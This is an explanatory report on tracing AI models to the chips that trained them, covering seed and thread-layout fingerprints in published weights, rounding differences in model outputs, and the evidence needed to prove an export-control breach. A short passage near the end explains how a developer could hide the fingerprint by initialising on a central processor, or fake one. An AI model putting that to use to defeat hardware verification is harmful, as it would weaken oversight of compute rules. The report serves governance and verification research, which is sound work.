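# Tracing an AI model to the chips and training run that produced it, and proving a breach of export or non-proliferation rules

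## What has to be traced, and what a proof consists of

Tracing an AI model means working out, after the developer has finished it, which chips computed it and which earlier model, if any, it was developed from. Leading models need huge numbers of specialised chips, only a few firms make the best ones, and governments have begun to restrict who may buy or use them. Fernholz reports in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* that the United States bars the export of Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips to China. When a company under such a restriction releases a powerful model, officials and competitors want to know what hardware it used. The model does not come with reliable information about this, and even good evidence about the chips falls well short of proof that anyone broke a rule.

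### How a model comes into being

A modern AI model is a network of simple calculating units in layers. Each connection between two units has a strength, which is a number called a weight. A model has billions of weights, and the largest models have more than a trillion. Training sets these values, and no engineer picks them individually. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the developer feeds the network examples, and when the network makes mistakes an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance.

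The weights need values before the first adjustment, so the developer's software fills them with random numbers, a step called initialisation. The generator produces the same sequence from the same starting number, the seed, so anyone who repeats the step with the same seed, software and type of chip gets the same values.

The training run is the single large computation that turns random weights into a useful model. Its main stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the same report. A large network does not fit into one chip's memory, so software splits the weights across many chips (Shavit, 2023, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*), which update their pieces together. The product is a base model. Developers usually then fine-tune it by continuing to train it on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Fine-tuning normally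 costs a small fraction of what the original run did, and a different company may do it.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, put all of this into one line of notation:

θ = A(θ⁰)

Here θ⁰ stands for the starting weights and θ for the finished ones. A stands for everything in between: the training data, the order in which they are used, the settings, and any randomness during the run. The developer trained the model from scratch if θ⁰ was generated randomly, and fine-tuned an existing model if θ⁰ is that model's finished weights.

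### What the file leaves out

A developer who publishes a model publishes the weights θ and often little else. According to the specification on docs.rs, a file in the common safetensors format begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists each block of weights by name, with its number type, dimensions and position in the file. It has room for free-form notes, but the format does not require anyone to record a chip, date, place or maker. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* shows part of GPT-2's header as an example. The notes hold one entry, a two-letter code for the file's format, and the rest of the excerpt describes blocks of weights. A developer could write more into the notes, but anyone who later handles the file could change them.

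Shavit points out that a set of weights is the nearly deterministic result of the run's settings, seed and data. Even if every number is rounded to a single bit, the piece of a network that sits on one chip has far more than 2 to the power of one million possible values, so two different runs will not produce the same piece by accident. Someone who has the settings and data can rerun the training and check that the result approximately matches, though it would probably not match digit for digit. But the training can't be run backward to recover A from the weights θ alone.

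Most public knowledge about training hardware comes from what developers choose to disclose. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) searched the descriptions, code and papers of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They found no sign of the training chips for more than 40 per cent of the models. The true share is probably higher, because they counted a mention of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, as strong evidence of Nvidia hardware, even though a model whose code can run on Nvidia chips may have been trained on others. Developers of closed models disclose no more. Anthropic and OpenAI have both had public links to several chip suppliers, but neither says which hardware trained which model.

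### Hardware and descent

Asking where a model came from can mean two things. The hardware question is which chips carried out the computation A. The descent question is whether the initial weights θ⁰ came from a random number generator or from somebody else's finished model.

An investigator can correctly identify the chips used to train a model and still accuse the wrong company. Suppose a firm downloads a model that another company trained on restricted chips, fine-tunes it for a week on permitted ones, and publishes the result under a new name. Fine-tuning leaves much of the original weights' structure in place, so a test for traces of the original initialisation would correctly identify the restricted chip, even though the firm never used it. An investigator therefore has to establish whether the model was derived from another before using a hardware trace as evidence against its publisher.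 A shared chip type doesn't prove that one model was derived from another, because unrelated models can start on the same type of chip.

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another without copying its weights, further complicates tracing. Zhu and colleagues treat a distilled model as independent of its teacher because it starts from its own random weights. That definition is right for a test on weights, but it leaves out one way capabilities pass from one model to another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation can speed the spread of advanced abilities even from models whose weights are private. A national label doesn't show any of this, so Cisco's *Models Don’t Have Passports* suggests describing a model's origins as a graph, with separate entries for base weights, training data, distillation teachers and infrastructure.

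### Seven links from model to violation

To show that a company broke a rule by training a model, an accuser has to establish seven things.

| Link | What must be true | Where evidence may lie |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type | The computation ran on a chip that the rule covers | Weights, the model's answers, purchase records |
| Use in training | That chip did the training itself, not just a side job | Training logs, estimates of the computing power required |
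| Place | The chip stood in a country, or a building, where the rule forbade it | Shipping papers, satellite images, inspections |
| Time | The purchase or the run happened while the rule applied | Logs, contracts, release dates |
| User | The accused party ran the computation, or had it run | Rental contracts, access records, tests of descent |
| Rule in force | A law, licence or agreement forbade this, and no exemption allowed it | Legal texts, licence files |
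| Knowledge | The accused party knew, or had reason to know | Messages, witnesses, false paperwork |

The first row is hard to establish because a rule can allow one product and bar a closely related one. According to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*, Nvidia's H100, H800 and H200 chips leave identical traces in a model's weights.

Uncertainty about the links also compounds. An accuser might be certain about the chip type and give each of the other six links a 90 per cent chance, assuming that the ones above it hold. The chance that the whole chain holds is then 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53 per cent. At 80 per cent a link, it is 26 per cent. Investigators rarely have figures like these, and a single document can settle several links together. For example, a rental contract with an address, dates and a customer's name is strong evidence of place,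 time and user.

Suppose the country of Arden forbids the export of its K9 chip to Belmark, and Tarn, a company in Belmark, publishes a model in June. Training changes a model's weights but does not wholly erase the random values they started from. An analyst finds that only the K9's method of generating random numbers reproduces the traces of those values in Tarn's model. The match holds across billions of weights, which rules out coincidence, so the evidence linking the model to this type of chip is about as strong as evidence can be.

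The same random starting values could have arisen in other ways. Tarn may have initialised the model on one borrowed K9 machine and trained it for ten weeks on older chips. It may have rented K9s over a network from a data centre in a third country, which Arden's rule did not cover. The run may have ended in March, before the rule took effect in April. Another company may have initialised and trained the model, and Tarn may only have fine-tuned it. Tarn may hold a licence, or a broker may have assured it that the machines contained permitted chips. A more precise match would not help the analyst choose between these explanations, so the accuser needs a different kind of evidence.

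In November 2026 the research group UnemploymentLabs matched six recent Chinese models to Blackwell chips. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* quotes the researchers as saying that the match "supports, without proving" the chips' use in training the models, and that it does not establish where the chips were or whether anyone violated export controls.

### The rules a model can break

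Non-proliferation terms are rules meant to stop a dangerous capability from spreading. For AI, the rules that already bind companies are mainly export controls, under which a government forbids the sale of certain chips to certain buyers or requires a licence. These controls can also cover models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by private letter, as ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* recounts. Licences and chip deals can add conditions about where the chips must stay, who may use them and for what. Treaties that would limit large training runs are still proposals. Shavit draws a parallel with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, since the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel and bomb material, just as the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. Under the rules Shavit has in mind, governments might require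 developers to report large runs, ban some of them outright, or make approval depend on the total computing power, the training data or the finished model's test scores.

The proof required under a treaty of that sort is a little different. A country could violate a limit on training runs with chips it had designed and built at home, so the accuser would have to show how much computing power the run consumed. The chip type would matter only for working out that figure. The accuser would still have to prove the place, time and user.

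### Evidence with and without the developer's help

An investigator can gather some evidence without the developer's cooperation. Published weights are one source. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also lists signs that a state can gather by itself, namely unusual energy use, hardware imports and financial transactions. These signs can reveal a large data centre, but they are much weaker evidence of what software ran inside it, and determined concealment can defeat them. On-site inspection gives firmer assurance, but the inspected country has to agree to it.

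Other evidence is available only if the developer supplies it or a court or inspector obtains it. Shavit calls the party that must account for its training the prover, and the party that checks the account the verifier. The prover would keep a training transcript containing the settings, the data in order, and intermediate copies of the weights. The verifier can use the transcript to test whether the claimed run would have produced the weights. This is much more powerful than guessing at A from θ, but it requires a developer that has kept the records and can be made to show them.

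*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) reported that nobody could determine a chip's location or owner after export with existing technology, and that reliably verifying which chips had trained a model, and for how long, was an open research problem. Even a developer that had trained on permitted chips would have had no established technical way to prove it to a government that suspected otherwise.

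How much an outsider can learn also depends on how the developer releases the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, examine every number in them, run the model on their own machines and compare it with other models. But most open-weight releases omit the training data and the code that ran the training, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets people send the model questions over a network, so an outsider has only the answers to work with.

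A model's answers can also carry traces of hardware, because different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders and round them differently. But Ríos and colleagues describe these as traces of the chip that serves the model to users, which may differ from the one that trained it, so they don't establish which chips were used for training. Outsiders can get neither weights nor answers from models that a company uses only internally. A developer can therefore avoid most of this scrutiny by not publishing its weights, but it has to decide that in advance, because nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it.

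## Chip traces in published weights

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit research group Unemployment Labs, matched six Chinese models to Blackwell chips. In the group's *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published on 12 November 2026, he examined models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, using only their published weights. He looked in each file for remnants of the random values that the model had started from, then searched for a seed and a type of chip that would have generated them.

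DePue's method uses the way weights depend on hardware as evidence. If the same seed gives different weights on different chips, anyone who works out how the weights arose also learns something about the chip. *Load Pytorch weights and see what seed it was trained on* is a thread on the user forum of PyTorch, the software library that most developers use to build and train models. A reply there said that nobody could find the seed behind a set of weights unless the developer had stored it along with a script for recreating the same setup, because different hardware might use different random number generators.

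### How the chip affects the starting values

A graphics chip runs hundreds of thousands of small tasks, called threads, at once. When PyTorch fills a block of weights with random numbers, it divides the positions among the threads. On graphics chips it uses a random number generator called Philox, which lets the threads work without waiting for one another. Many other generators would be slower because they compute each number from the one before it.

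Philox takes a key, which comes from the seed, and a counter, which sets the position in the sequence. PyTorch's counter consists of four 32-bit whole numbers. Philox multiplies two of them by fixed constants, mixes the products with the key and the other two numbers, and reorders the results. After ten rounds, it outputs four numbers that look random, but the same key and counter always produce the same four. Each thread writes its thread number into part of the counter, so it has its own sequence and can work independently. PyTorch then usually converts the outputs into values from a bell curve, which become the starting weights.

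The number of threads depends on how many processor cores the chip has. Nvidia calls these cores streaming multiprocessors, or SMs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, each SM on a Hopper or Blackwell chip runs 2,048 threads when it fills a large block of weights. Multiplying by the number of SMs gives the total, T:

| Chips | SMs | Threads (T) | Thread that fills position 1,000,000 |
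|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H800, H200 and the SXM version of the H100) | 132 | 270,336 | 188,992 |
| Blackwell B200 and B300 | 148 | 303,104 | 90,688 |
| Blackwell GB200 and GB300 | 152 | 311,296 | 66,112 |

The last column follows from how PyTorch divides the work. PyTorch reads the SM count and thread capacity from the chip and gives each thread one position in turn, then starts again from the first thread. Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, repeats DePue's simplified example, in which 48 workers share the job and the first fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 workers, the same three random numbers end up in positions 1, 41 and 81.

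In general, if positions, threads and turns all count from zero, the starting value at position p is

w(p) = F(seed, p mod T, ⌊p ÷ T⌋)

where F stands for Philox and the conversion to a bell curve. The term p mod T is the remainder after dividing p by T, and it gives the thread. The last term is the whole-number part of the division, which is how many positions that thread has already filled. For position 1,000,000 the whole-number part is 3 on all three kinds of chip, but the remainders differ, so three different threads supply the value and the weights come out different.

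The same seed does give the same values at the beginning of a large block. All three layouts agree up to position 270,335, because each thread is still writing its first number. At position 270,336 a Hopper chip has used every thread once, so thread 0 writes its second number, while a Blackwell chip still has unused threads. From there on, a Hopper chip and a Blackwell chip never use the same thread on the same turn for the same position. Counting turns from zero, a match on turn s would require s × 270,336 to equal s × 303,104 (or s × 311,296), which is possible only when s is zero. The two Blackwell layouts agree with each other until position 303,104.

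An investigator therefore needs surviving values from far enough into the block. Suppose each row of a block holds 4,096 numbers. The first 66 rows would be the same on all three layouts. Row 67 would distinguish Hopper from Blackwell, and row 75 would distinguish the two Blackwell layouts. A block too small to occupy all of a chip's threads would not help identify the chip.

Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, notes that the whole finding rests on one inferred number, the thread count. Memory size and speed don't affect the layout, so the method can't distinguish chips with the same number of SMs. It can only narrow the chip down to a B200 or B300.

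### Which starting values survive

Training changes nearly every weight from its starting value. The main exception is in the embedding table, near the model's input, which has one row of numbers for each token (a word, part of a word or symbol from a fixed list). The training algorithm corrects a token's row when that token appears in the data. Kasanmascheff notes that the list can include symbols that never appear. The algorithm then has no error to correct in their rows, so those rows can keep their starting values through the whole run.

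The initial values in an unused row don't always stay the same during training. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a tiny fraction at each step. This would scale all the values in the row by the same proportion, so its pattern would remain. The row would no longer equal the regenerated values, but an investigator could still look for a correlation between them.

Correlation can also reveal traces in weights that training did change. If the correlation between the original and final values of n weights is ρ, the match is about ρ√n standard deviations (sigma) above chance. A correlation of 0.005 is much too faint to notice in a single row, but over 100 million weights it comes to 0.005 × 10,000, or 50 sigma. In a model with hundreds of billions of weights, an investigator could detect even fainter traces.

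*SeedPrints*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, offers separate evidence that a model keeps some mark of its seed. It found that even an untrained model has slight biases in its predictions, which depend on the seed. In experiments on models built like LLaMA and Qwen, two well-known families of open models, these biases remained statistically detectable throughout training. The paper uses them to test whether one model descends from another, so it does not confirm that anyone can read a chip type from a model. It does make it less surprising that starting values leave traces after months of training.

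### Searching for the seed

The investigator doesn't know the seed or the layout, and has to try combinations. For each guess, a program computes the values that would have been in the surviving positions and compares them with the published ones. Each attempt takes little compute because Philox can calculate the value at any position without generating the earlier ones. DePue tried roughly 6 trillion combinations, enough to test all 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds against about 1,400 layouts each. The layout depends on more than the chip, because developers split large blocks among many chips in various ways and each chip then fills its own piece.

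With so many attempts, some wrong combinations will look partly right. Six trillion is a little more than 2 to the power of 42, so picking out one combination takes about 42 bits of information, or the answers to 42 yes-or-no questions. If each surviving weight supplies only eight bits, six weights supply 48 bits, and about one search in 47 of this size would still find an accidental match to all six. With twelve weights, the chance is less than one in ten quadrillion. A single row has thousands of weights, so one row that matches in every digit is far more evidence than a search of this size requires.

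DePue reports the strength of the matches in sigma. Unemployment Labs puts the best accidental match in a search of 6 trillion combinations at about 8 sigma, which is slightly cautious, since a bell-curve calculation gives a little over 7. Each of the six models has at least one match of 49 sigma or more, the highest match is 1,385 sigma, and no individual test that DePue reports falls below 20. On the same bell curve, the chance that the search would produce even one 20-sigma match by luck is around 1 in 10 to the power of 75. If DePue's scores follow the ρ√n formula, the 1,385-sigma match must involve at least 1.9 million weights, because a perfect correlation scores √n.

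These figures rule out luck, but a software fault or a mistaken assumption about the weights could also produce a high score. Several of DePue's checks address these possibilities. He kept some weights out of the search and tested the recovered settings on them afterwards. Changing the seed by one destroyed the match, according to Kasanmascheff, and Tom's Hardware reports the same result when the researchers changed the numbers of SMs and threads. If a fault made any set of weights look as if it came from Blackwell chips, the match would probably have survived those changes.

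### What the physical chips reproduced

In the most direct test, DePue ran unmodified PyTorch on real chips. He had found the same seed in two DeepSeek models, DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (April 2026), so he could hold the seed fixed and change only the chip. He used an H100, from the Hopper generation, and a B300, from the Blackwell generation.

| Model | On the H100 | On the B300 |
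|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Reproduced all 57,344 surviving values | Did not reproduce them |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Did not reproduce the selected rows | Reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows bit for bit |

According to the Russian article *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), 16 of the other 24 rows of V4-Flash were closely correlated with the regenerated values, and training had partly changed the remaining eight. The Vietnamese news site Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* gives 461 reproduced rows, the sum of the 445 exact rows and the 16 close ones.

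The result for V3 is as important as the one for V4-Flash. The H100 matched V3's weights and the B300 did not, which fits DeepSeek's disclosure that it trained V3 on H800s, since these share the H100's layout. This makes it less likely that the B300 matched V4-Flash for some reason unrelated to the layout, such as a convention in DeepSeek's software.

DePue also rented a GB200 and tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, for which he had 13 surviving rows. Kasanmascheff reports that the chip reproduced all 13. Soha describes this as a very high correlation, a slightly weaker claim than the bit-for-bit match for V4-Flash.

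For the other four models DePue has identified the layout only by computation.

| Developer | Latest earlier model on Hopper | Model matched to Blackwell | SMs | Test on a physical Blackwell chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (April 2026) | 148 | Yes, B300 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | 152 | No |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 152 | Yes, GB200 |
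| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K3.1-Pro (November 2026) | 152 | No |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 (April 2026) | MiniMax-M3 (June 2026) | 148 | No |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | 152 | No |

Kimi K3.1-Pro starts from the same seed as K3, and Unemployment Labs suggests it may be K3 with further training. If so, the six models came from five training runs.

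Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot released six weeks before K3, shows why an investigator should examine more than one part of a file. Most of its weights date from the Hopper period, but a small part matches a B200 or B300. Moonshot seems to have taken an older model and added new weights generated on newer chips. An investigator who examined only the old part would have missed the Blackwell chips, and examining only the new part would have led them to class the whole model as a Blackwell product. The new part has the 148-SM layout, whereas K3 has the 152-SM one, so Moonshot apparently used two kinds of Blackwell chip.

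Many Chinese models showed no sign of Blackwell. The newest models DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper. He found no Nvidia fingerprint in LongCat-2.0, which Meituan says it trained entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", clusters of chips designed specifically for AI. Kasanmascheff adds that DePue also recovered no signature from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. These negative results are reassuring about the method, because a test biased toward finding Blackwell would have flagged more of these models.

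### What 24 correct readings allow

DePue also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and all 24 readings agreed with the disclosures. For example, Nvidia's technical report on its Nemotron-3 Ultra model names the GB200 for one phase of training, and the method finds 152 SMs.

A method that is sometimes wrong can still get all 24 cases right. If the cases are independent and the true error rate is e, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − e)²⁴. That chance is 29 per cent when the error rate is 5 per cent, and it falls to 5 per cent when the error rate is about 11.7 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the result therefore rules out error rates above roughly 12 per cent, but not lower ones.

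The limit on the error rate is looser for the error that would hurt an innocent company, which is reading Blackwell in a model trained on other chips. Only the models in the sample that weren't trained on Blackwell can reveal that error. If 12 of the 24 were Hopper models, reading all 12 correctly would rule out only false-Blackwell rates above 22 per cent. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since a developer that discloses its hardware generally has no reason to hide it. Ríos and colleagues found that developers of popular open models disclose their training hardware only sparsely, so a much larger sample would be difficult to assemble.

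None of this much weakens the result for V4-Flash, because the bit-for-bit match on a B300 is strong evidence even without the results for the other models. The error rate matters more for MiniMax-M3 and Ling-3.1-flash, for which DePue has no physical test.

### From starting values to training

The fingerprint comes from initialisation, which takes a tiny fraction of the computing time that training does. The researchers acknowledge, Barik reports in *The Indian Express*, that a developer may have trained its model on different chips from those that initialised it. DePue's estimate of how many Blackwell chips the runs needed assumes that the same hardware was used for both.

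The 24-model check is the strongest evidence against this objection. The method identifies the hardware used for initialisation, while the disclosures in that sample cover the hardware used for training. If developers often initialised models on one generation of chip and trained them on another, some of the 24 readings should have disagreed with the disclosures, and none did. Developers normally start a run on the cluster that will carry it out, where each chip first generates the starting weights for its own part of the model. Moving those weights from another cluster would be extra work with no obvious benefit. A Chinese company would have even less reason to initialise a model on restricted chips and then train it on permitted ones.

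However, a company with a few Blackwell machines for experiments might have developed its software and saved the starting weights on them, then run the main job on a larger Hopper cluster. A long run may also move from one kind of chip to another partway through. For example, the GB200 is mentioned for only one phase of Nemotron-3 Ultra. So the fingerprint makes it likely that Blackwell chips did at least some of the training on these models, but it doesn't show how much.

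### The AMD alternative

DePue has identified one other chip that could have produced the same layouts, the MI300X from AMD, Nvidia's American competitor. It can also run PyTorch. It has 304 compute units, AMD's counterpart to SMs, and in its normal configuration it would produce a very different layout from any Blackwell chip. But an operator can make only some of the units available. When DePue ran a physical MI300X with 148 and then 152 units active, it reproduced both Blackwell layouts.

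Kasanmascheff ruled out AMD chips for V4-Flash by looking at the values themselves. Even when the layout is identical, Nvidia and AMD chips sometimes compute slightly different numbers. He reports that the two companies' chips give different results for 377 of the surviving values in V4-Flash. Of these, 363 matched Nvidia's result, none matched AMD's, and 14 matched neither, perhaps because training had altered them.

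DePue has not been able to do the same for the other five models, possibly because their surviving values aren't exact enough. The test depends on tiny differences, which are lost in a row that only correlates with the original. If the 13 rows of Kimi K3 are very close correlations, as Soha describes them, this would explain how K3 can match a physical GB200 while the AMD question remains open.

DePue considers AMD very unlikely for these five because every chip in the initialising cluster would have needed the same unusual configuration. This argument is more persuasive for MiniMax-M3, with its 148 SMs, than for the four models with 152. An operator who split each MI300X into two equal parts would get 152 compute units per part, which happens to match the GB200's number. Even so, three separate companies would have had to move from Nvidia's Hopper chips to AMD chips in the same half-chip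 configuration, all within about six months. A simpler explanation is that all three bought the next Nvidia generation. Using AMD's chip would not clear the companies anyway, because the United States also restricts its export to China.

### Hopper readings and missing fingerprints

A Hopper result is much weaker evidence of an export breach than a Blackwell result, because the H800, the H200 and the SXM version of the H100 share one fingerprint, but export rules treat them differently. When Unemployment Labs lists the H800 beside DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2, it is repeating what the developer disclosed. Mahadik reports in *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* that the US government now lets Nvidia ship the H200 to China in return for 25 per cent of the sales. A Hopper fingerprint in a new Chinese model could therefore come from a chip the company bought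 legally or from one it didn't, and the weights can't show which.

A model may also have no fingerprint because its developers generated the starting values on the computer's central processor. PyTorch uses a different random number generator there, and the number of SMs on the graphics chip doesn't affect the result. Such a model could be trained entirely on Blackwell chips without leaving this kind of trace. The missing fingerprint in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is therefore no evidence that DeepSeek had stopped using Blackwell. Likewise, the missing fingerprint in LongCat-2.0 is consistent with Meituan's account but doesn't confirm it.

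The method is easy to evade now that it is public. A developer that wants to hide its chips can initialise its next model on a central processor, which takes a small code change. Deleting the unused rows from the embedding table before release would be less effective, because fainter traces could remain in the rest of the weights. Developers cannot reliably remove the traces from models they have already released, because others may have kept copies.

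A fingerprint can also be faked. DePue's search had to calculate what each layout would produce, and a developer with Hopper chips could use the same calculation to give a model Blackwell starting values. No Chinese company has an obvious reason to do so, but in a dispute over a model that had passed through several hands, an investigator would need to be sure that the file was the one the developer released.

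### Place, date and owner

The layout is the same wherever the chip is and whoever owns it. Mahadik mentions Chinese companies that remotely use rented data centres in Malaysia and Singapore, which is currently legal as far as Tom's Hardware could tell. American officials had earlier accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of using Blackwell chips. The fingerprints support that accusation, but not the officials' claims about where the chips were or how the companies got them.

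The weights contain no date either. An investigator can at least set limits, since nobody could have used a B200 before Nvidia made it and the run must have ended before the developer released the model. For a model that descends from another, the later limit comes from the ancestor. If Kimi K3.1-Pro inherited its starting values from K3, Moonshot generated them before July 2026, and the release of K3.1-Pro in November is no evidence that the company still had access to the chips that autumn. Kimi K2.7-Code puts Moonshot's first known use of Blackwell at least six weeks before K3's release, which could matter if a rule changed in between.

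Of the seven links, the study provides very strong evidence of chip type for V4-Flash and good evidence of it for the other five models. It gives reasonable support for use in training and a rough limit on time. It cannot establish place, who operated the chips, or what the accused party knew.

### Replication so far

Checking DePue's results should be much easier than getting them. The search for a seed took trillions of attempts, but once someone knows the seed and layout, a single run on the right chip can confirm them. Anyone can download the weights and PyTorch, and DePue tested Kimi K3 on a rented machine.

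There was still little independent checking in the days after publication. According to Soha, DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic independently verified the results, but he has not named them. Both companies compete with the developers in the study, so a check by a named group with no stake would be stronger evidence. Soha also cites a 14 November analysis by the outlet New Runtime, which found that the public code repository had data for five sets of weights but not for DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro. By then, no outside group had repeated all the tests on physical chips.

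Soha describes DePue's code as public, while Kasanmascheff reports that reviewers can get the reproduction scripts, the selected rows and the test outputs on request. Both could be true if the repository contains only part of the material. The two models missing from the repository are among the four that DePue has not tested on a physical chip, so the public evidence for them is weaker than for V4-Flash.

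The developers could help settle the matter, because their logs should record the seed and the machines each run started on. The Vanguard found no comment from any of the four companies in the sources it reviewed.

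## Identifying the chip from a model's answers

DePue's method needs published weights, which a closed model lacks, but a closed model's answers also depend slightly on the hardware. Two types of chip running the same model on the same question usually produce slightly different numbers, and occasionally the difference changes a word in the answer. Unlike the traces of initialisation, these differences arise anew each time the model runs.

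### Why chips produce different numbers

A computer keeps a limited number of significant digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect the result. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, illustrate this with an imaginary computer that stores whole numbers up to 10 exactly and rounds larger ones to the nearest ten. It can add 7, 4 and −5 in two ways:

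(7 + 4) − 5 → 10 − 5 = 5

7 + (4 − 5) → 7 − 1 = 6

The correct answer is 6. In the first line the computer rounds 11 down to 10 and never recovers the missing 1.

Real chips keep more digits, but they do billions of additions for each answer and split long sums among many units. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explains what determines the order of the additions. Nvidia's hardware fixes part of it. On the A100, from the generation before Hopper, one basic step adds eight products to a running total. Software determines the rest, because Nvidia's mathematical library selects from many routines according to the chip, the size of the matrices and the library's version. Chips also differ in how they approximate operations such as square roots.

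In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) multiplied 0.02 by 0.005 and added up 10,000 copies of the product, which should come to exactly 1. An A100 gave 0.99999994 and an H100 gave 0.99999905.

A language model turns numbers like these into a probability for each possible next token. Such tiny differences rarely change which token is most likely unless two tokens are almost tied, so an investigator either looks for questions that produce near-ties or reads the probabilities directly.

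### The first experiments

The idea of using these differences as forensic evidence goes back to Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme's *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines* (2021). They ran three small image-recognition models on nine computers, using ordinary processors rather than graphics chips. The exact outputs fell into four to six groups, depending on the model, and the groups largely matched processor generations.

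Most users see only the label a model gives an image, and such small differences usually don't change it. Schlögl and his co-authors therefore altered images step by step until the model was almost evenly split between two labels. One of their handwritten digits was labelled a 9 on an Intel processor and a 4 on an AMD one. They made 100 of these images for each model, and the label changed between machines for 48, 12 and 3 per cent of them. A follow-up paper, *iNNformant* (2021), suggested using such images to catch customers who run a model on hardware their licence doesn't cover.

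In 2023 Schlögl and colleagues extended the work to 75 platforms, 11 of them with graphics chips. The same model and input produced up to 26 different outputs. Every graphics chip gave a result that no other platform gave, but 39 of the 99 results on graphics chips were not repeatable even on the same chip. The software timed several algorithms just before the first run and kept the fastest, so a brief delay in the machine could change the choice. One P100 chip produced four different results in 33 runs. An investigator would need to know all of a chip's possible results before using any of them to identify the chip.

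### Hardware and Software Platform Inference

Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, started from a commercial problem. A customer who pays for a model running on H100s has no way to check that the provider uses them. Their first method searches for inputs that give different labels on different chips. It runs an input X on two chips, H and H′, which give the labels y and y′, and computes

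ℒ(F_H(X), y′) + ℒ(F_H′(X), y)

Here F_H(X) is the model's output on chip H, and ℒ measures how badly an output fits a label. The method then changes X in small steps that increase the total. At first both chips give the same label, so the steps move X toward the boundary with another label. Near the boundary, a rounding difference can make the two chips give different labels.

This method worked for image models on an RTX 8000 and an H100, but not on an RTX 8000 and an RTX 2080 Ti, two Nvidia chips with very similar designs. It was also unsuitable for language models, because text changes by whole tokens rather than by the tiny amounts possible in an image, and this made the search unstable.

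For language models, the researchers used a second method that needs no specially built inputs. They asked the model for random words, because many words are then about equally likely and have similar scores. For each word they collected the 256 highest scores, split each score into its stored sign, exponent and fraction, and trained a classifier on answers from known systems. The classifier works because some binary digits are 1 more often on one chip than on another.

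| What the investigator knows | What the classifier had to tell apart | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | A100 and A6000 chips | 100% | 50% |
| The model | 18 combinations of three chips, two number formats and three software routines | 83.9% | 5.6% |
| The model, on widely used serving software | 16 combinations of two chips, two number formats and other settings | 99.1% | 6.3% |
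| Other models only | Four number formats | 22.7–60.3% | 25% |

In the first three rows, the investigator has the weights and can run the model on reference chips. In the 18-way test, which used two number formats, the classifier was right every time for models in BF16 and between 64 and 74 per cent of the time for models in FP16.

The last row is the one that resembles a closed model. In these tests the classifier only had to recognise the number format, and for one unseen model it did worse than chance. These results are much weaker than the paper's abstract suggests when it says the findings demonstrate that it is feasible to infer the chip type from models whose insides are hidden. Nobody has shown by this method that an outsider can name the chip behind an unknown language model.

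The method also needs the scores, which many services don't return. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that only 23 per cent of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, provided probabilities on request. Those that did included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models.

### Text alone

Wimbauer and colleagues developed a method that does not need scores. They built 30 systems by combining different serving software with three chips (the H100, the A100 and the smaller L4) and sent them all the same prompts. Some prompts were yes-or-no questions, and others asked the model to find a number in a long text, recall a strange string of characters or repeat a sentence 100 times. Asked whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, the same model gave "yes" a probability of 38 per cent on an A100 and 56 per cent on an H100 with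 different software, so its answer changed from no to yes.

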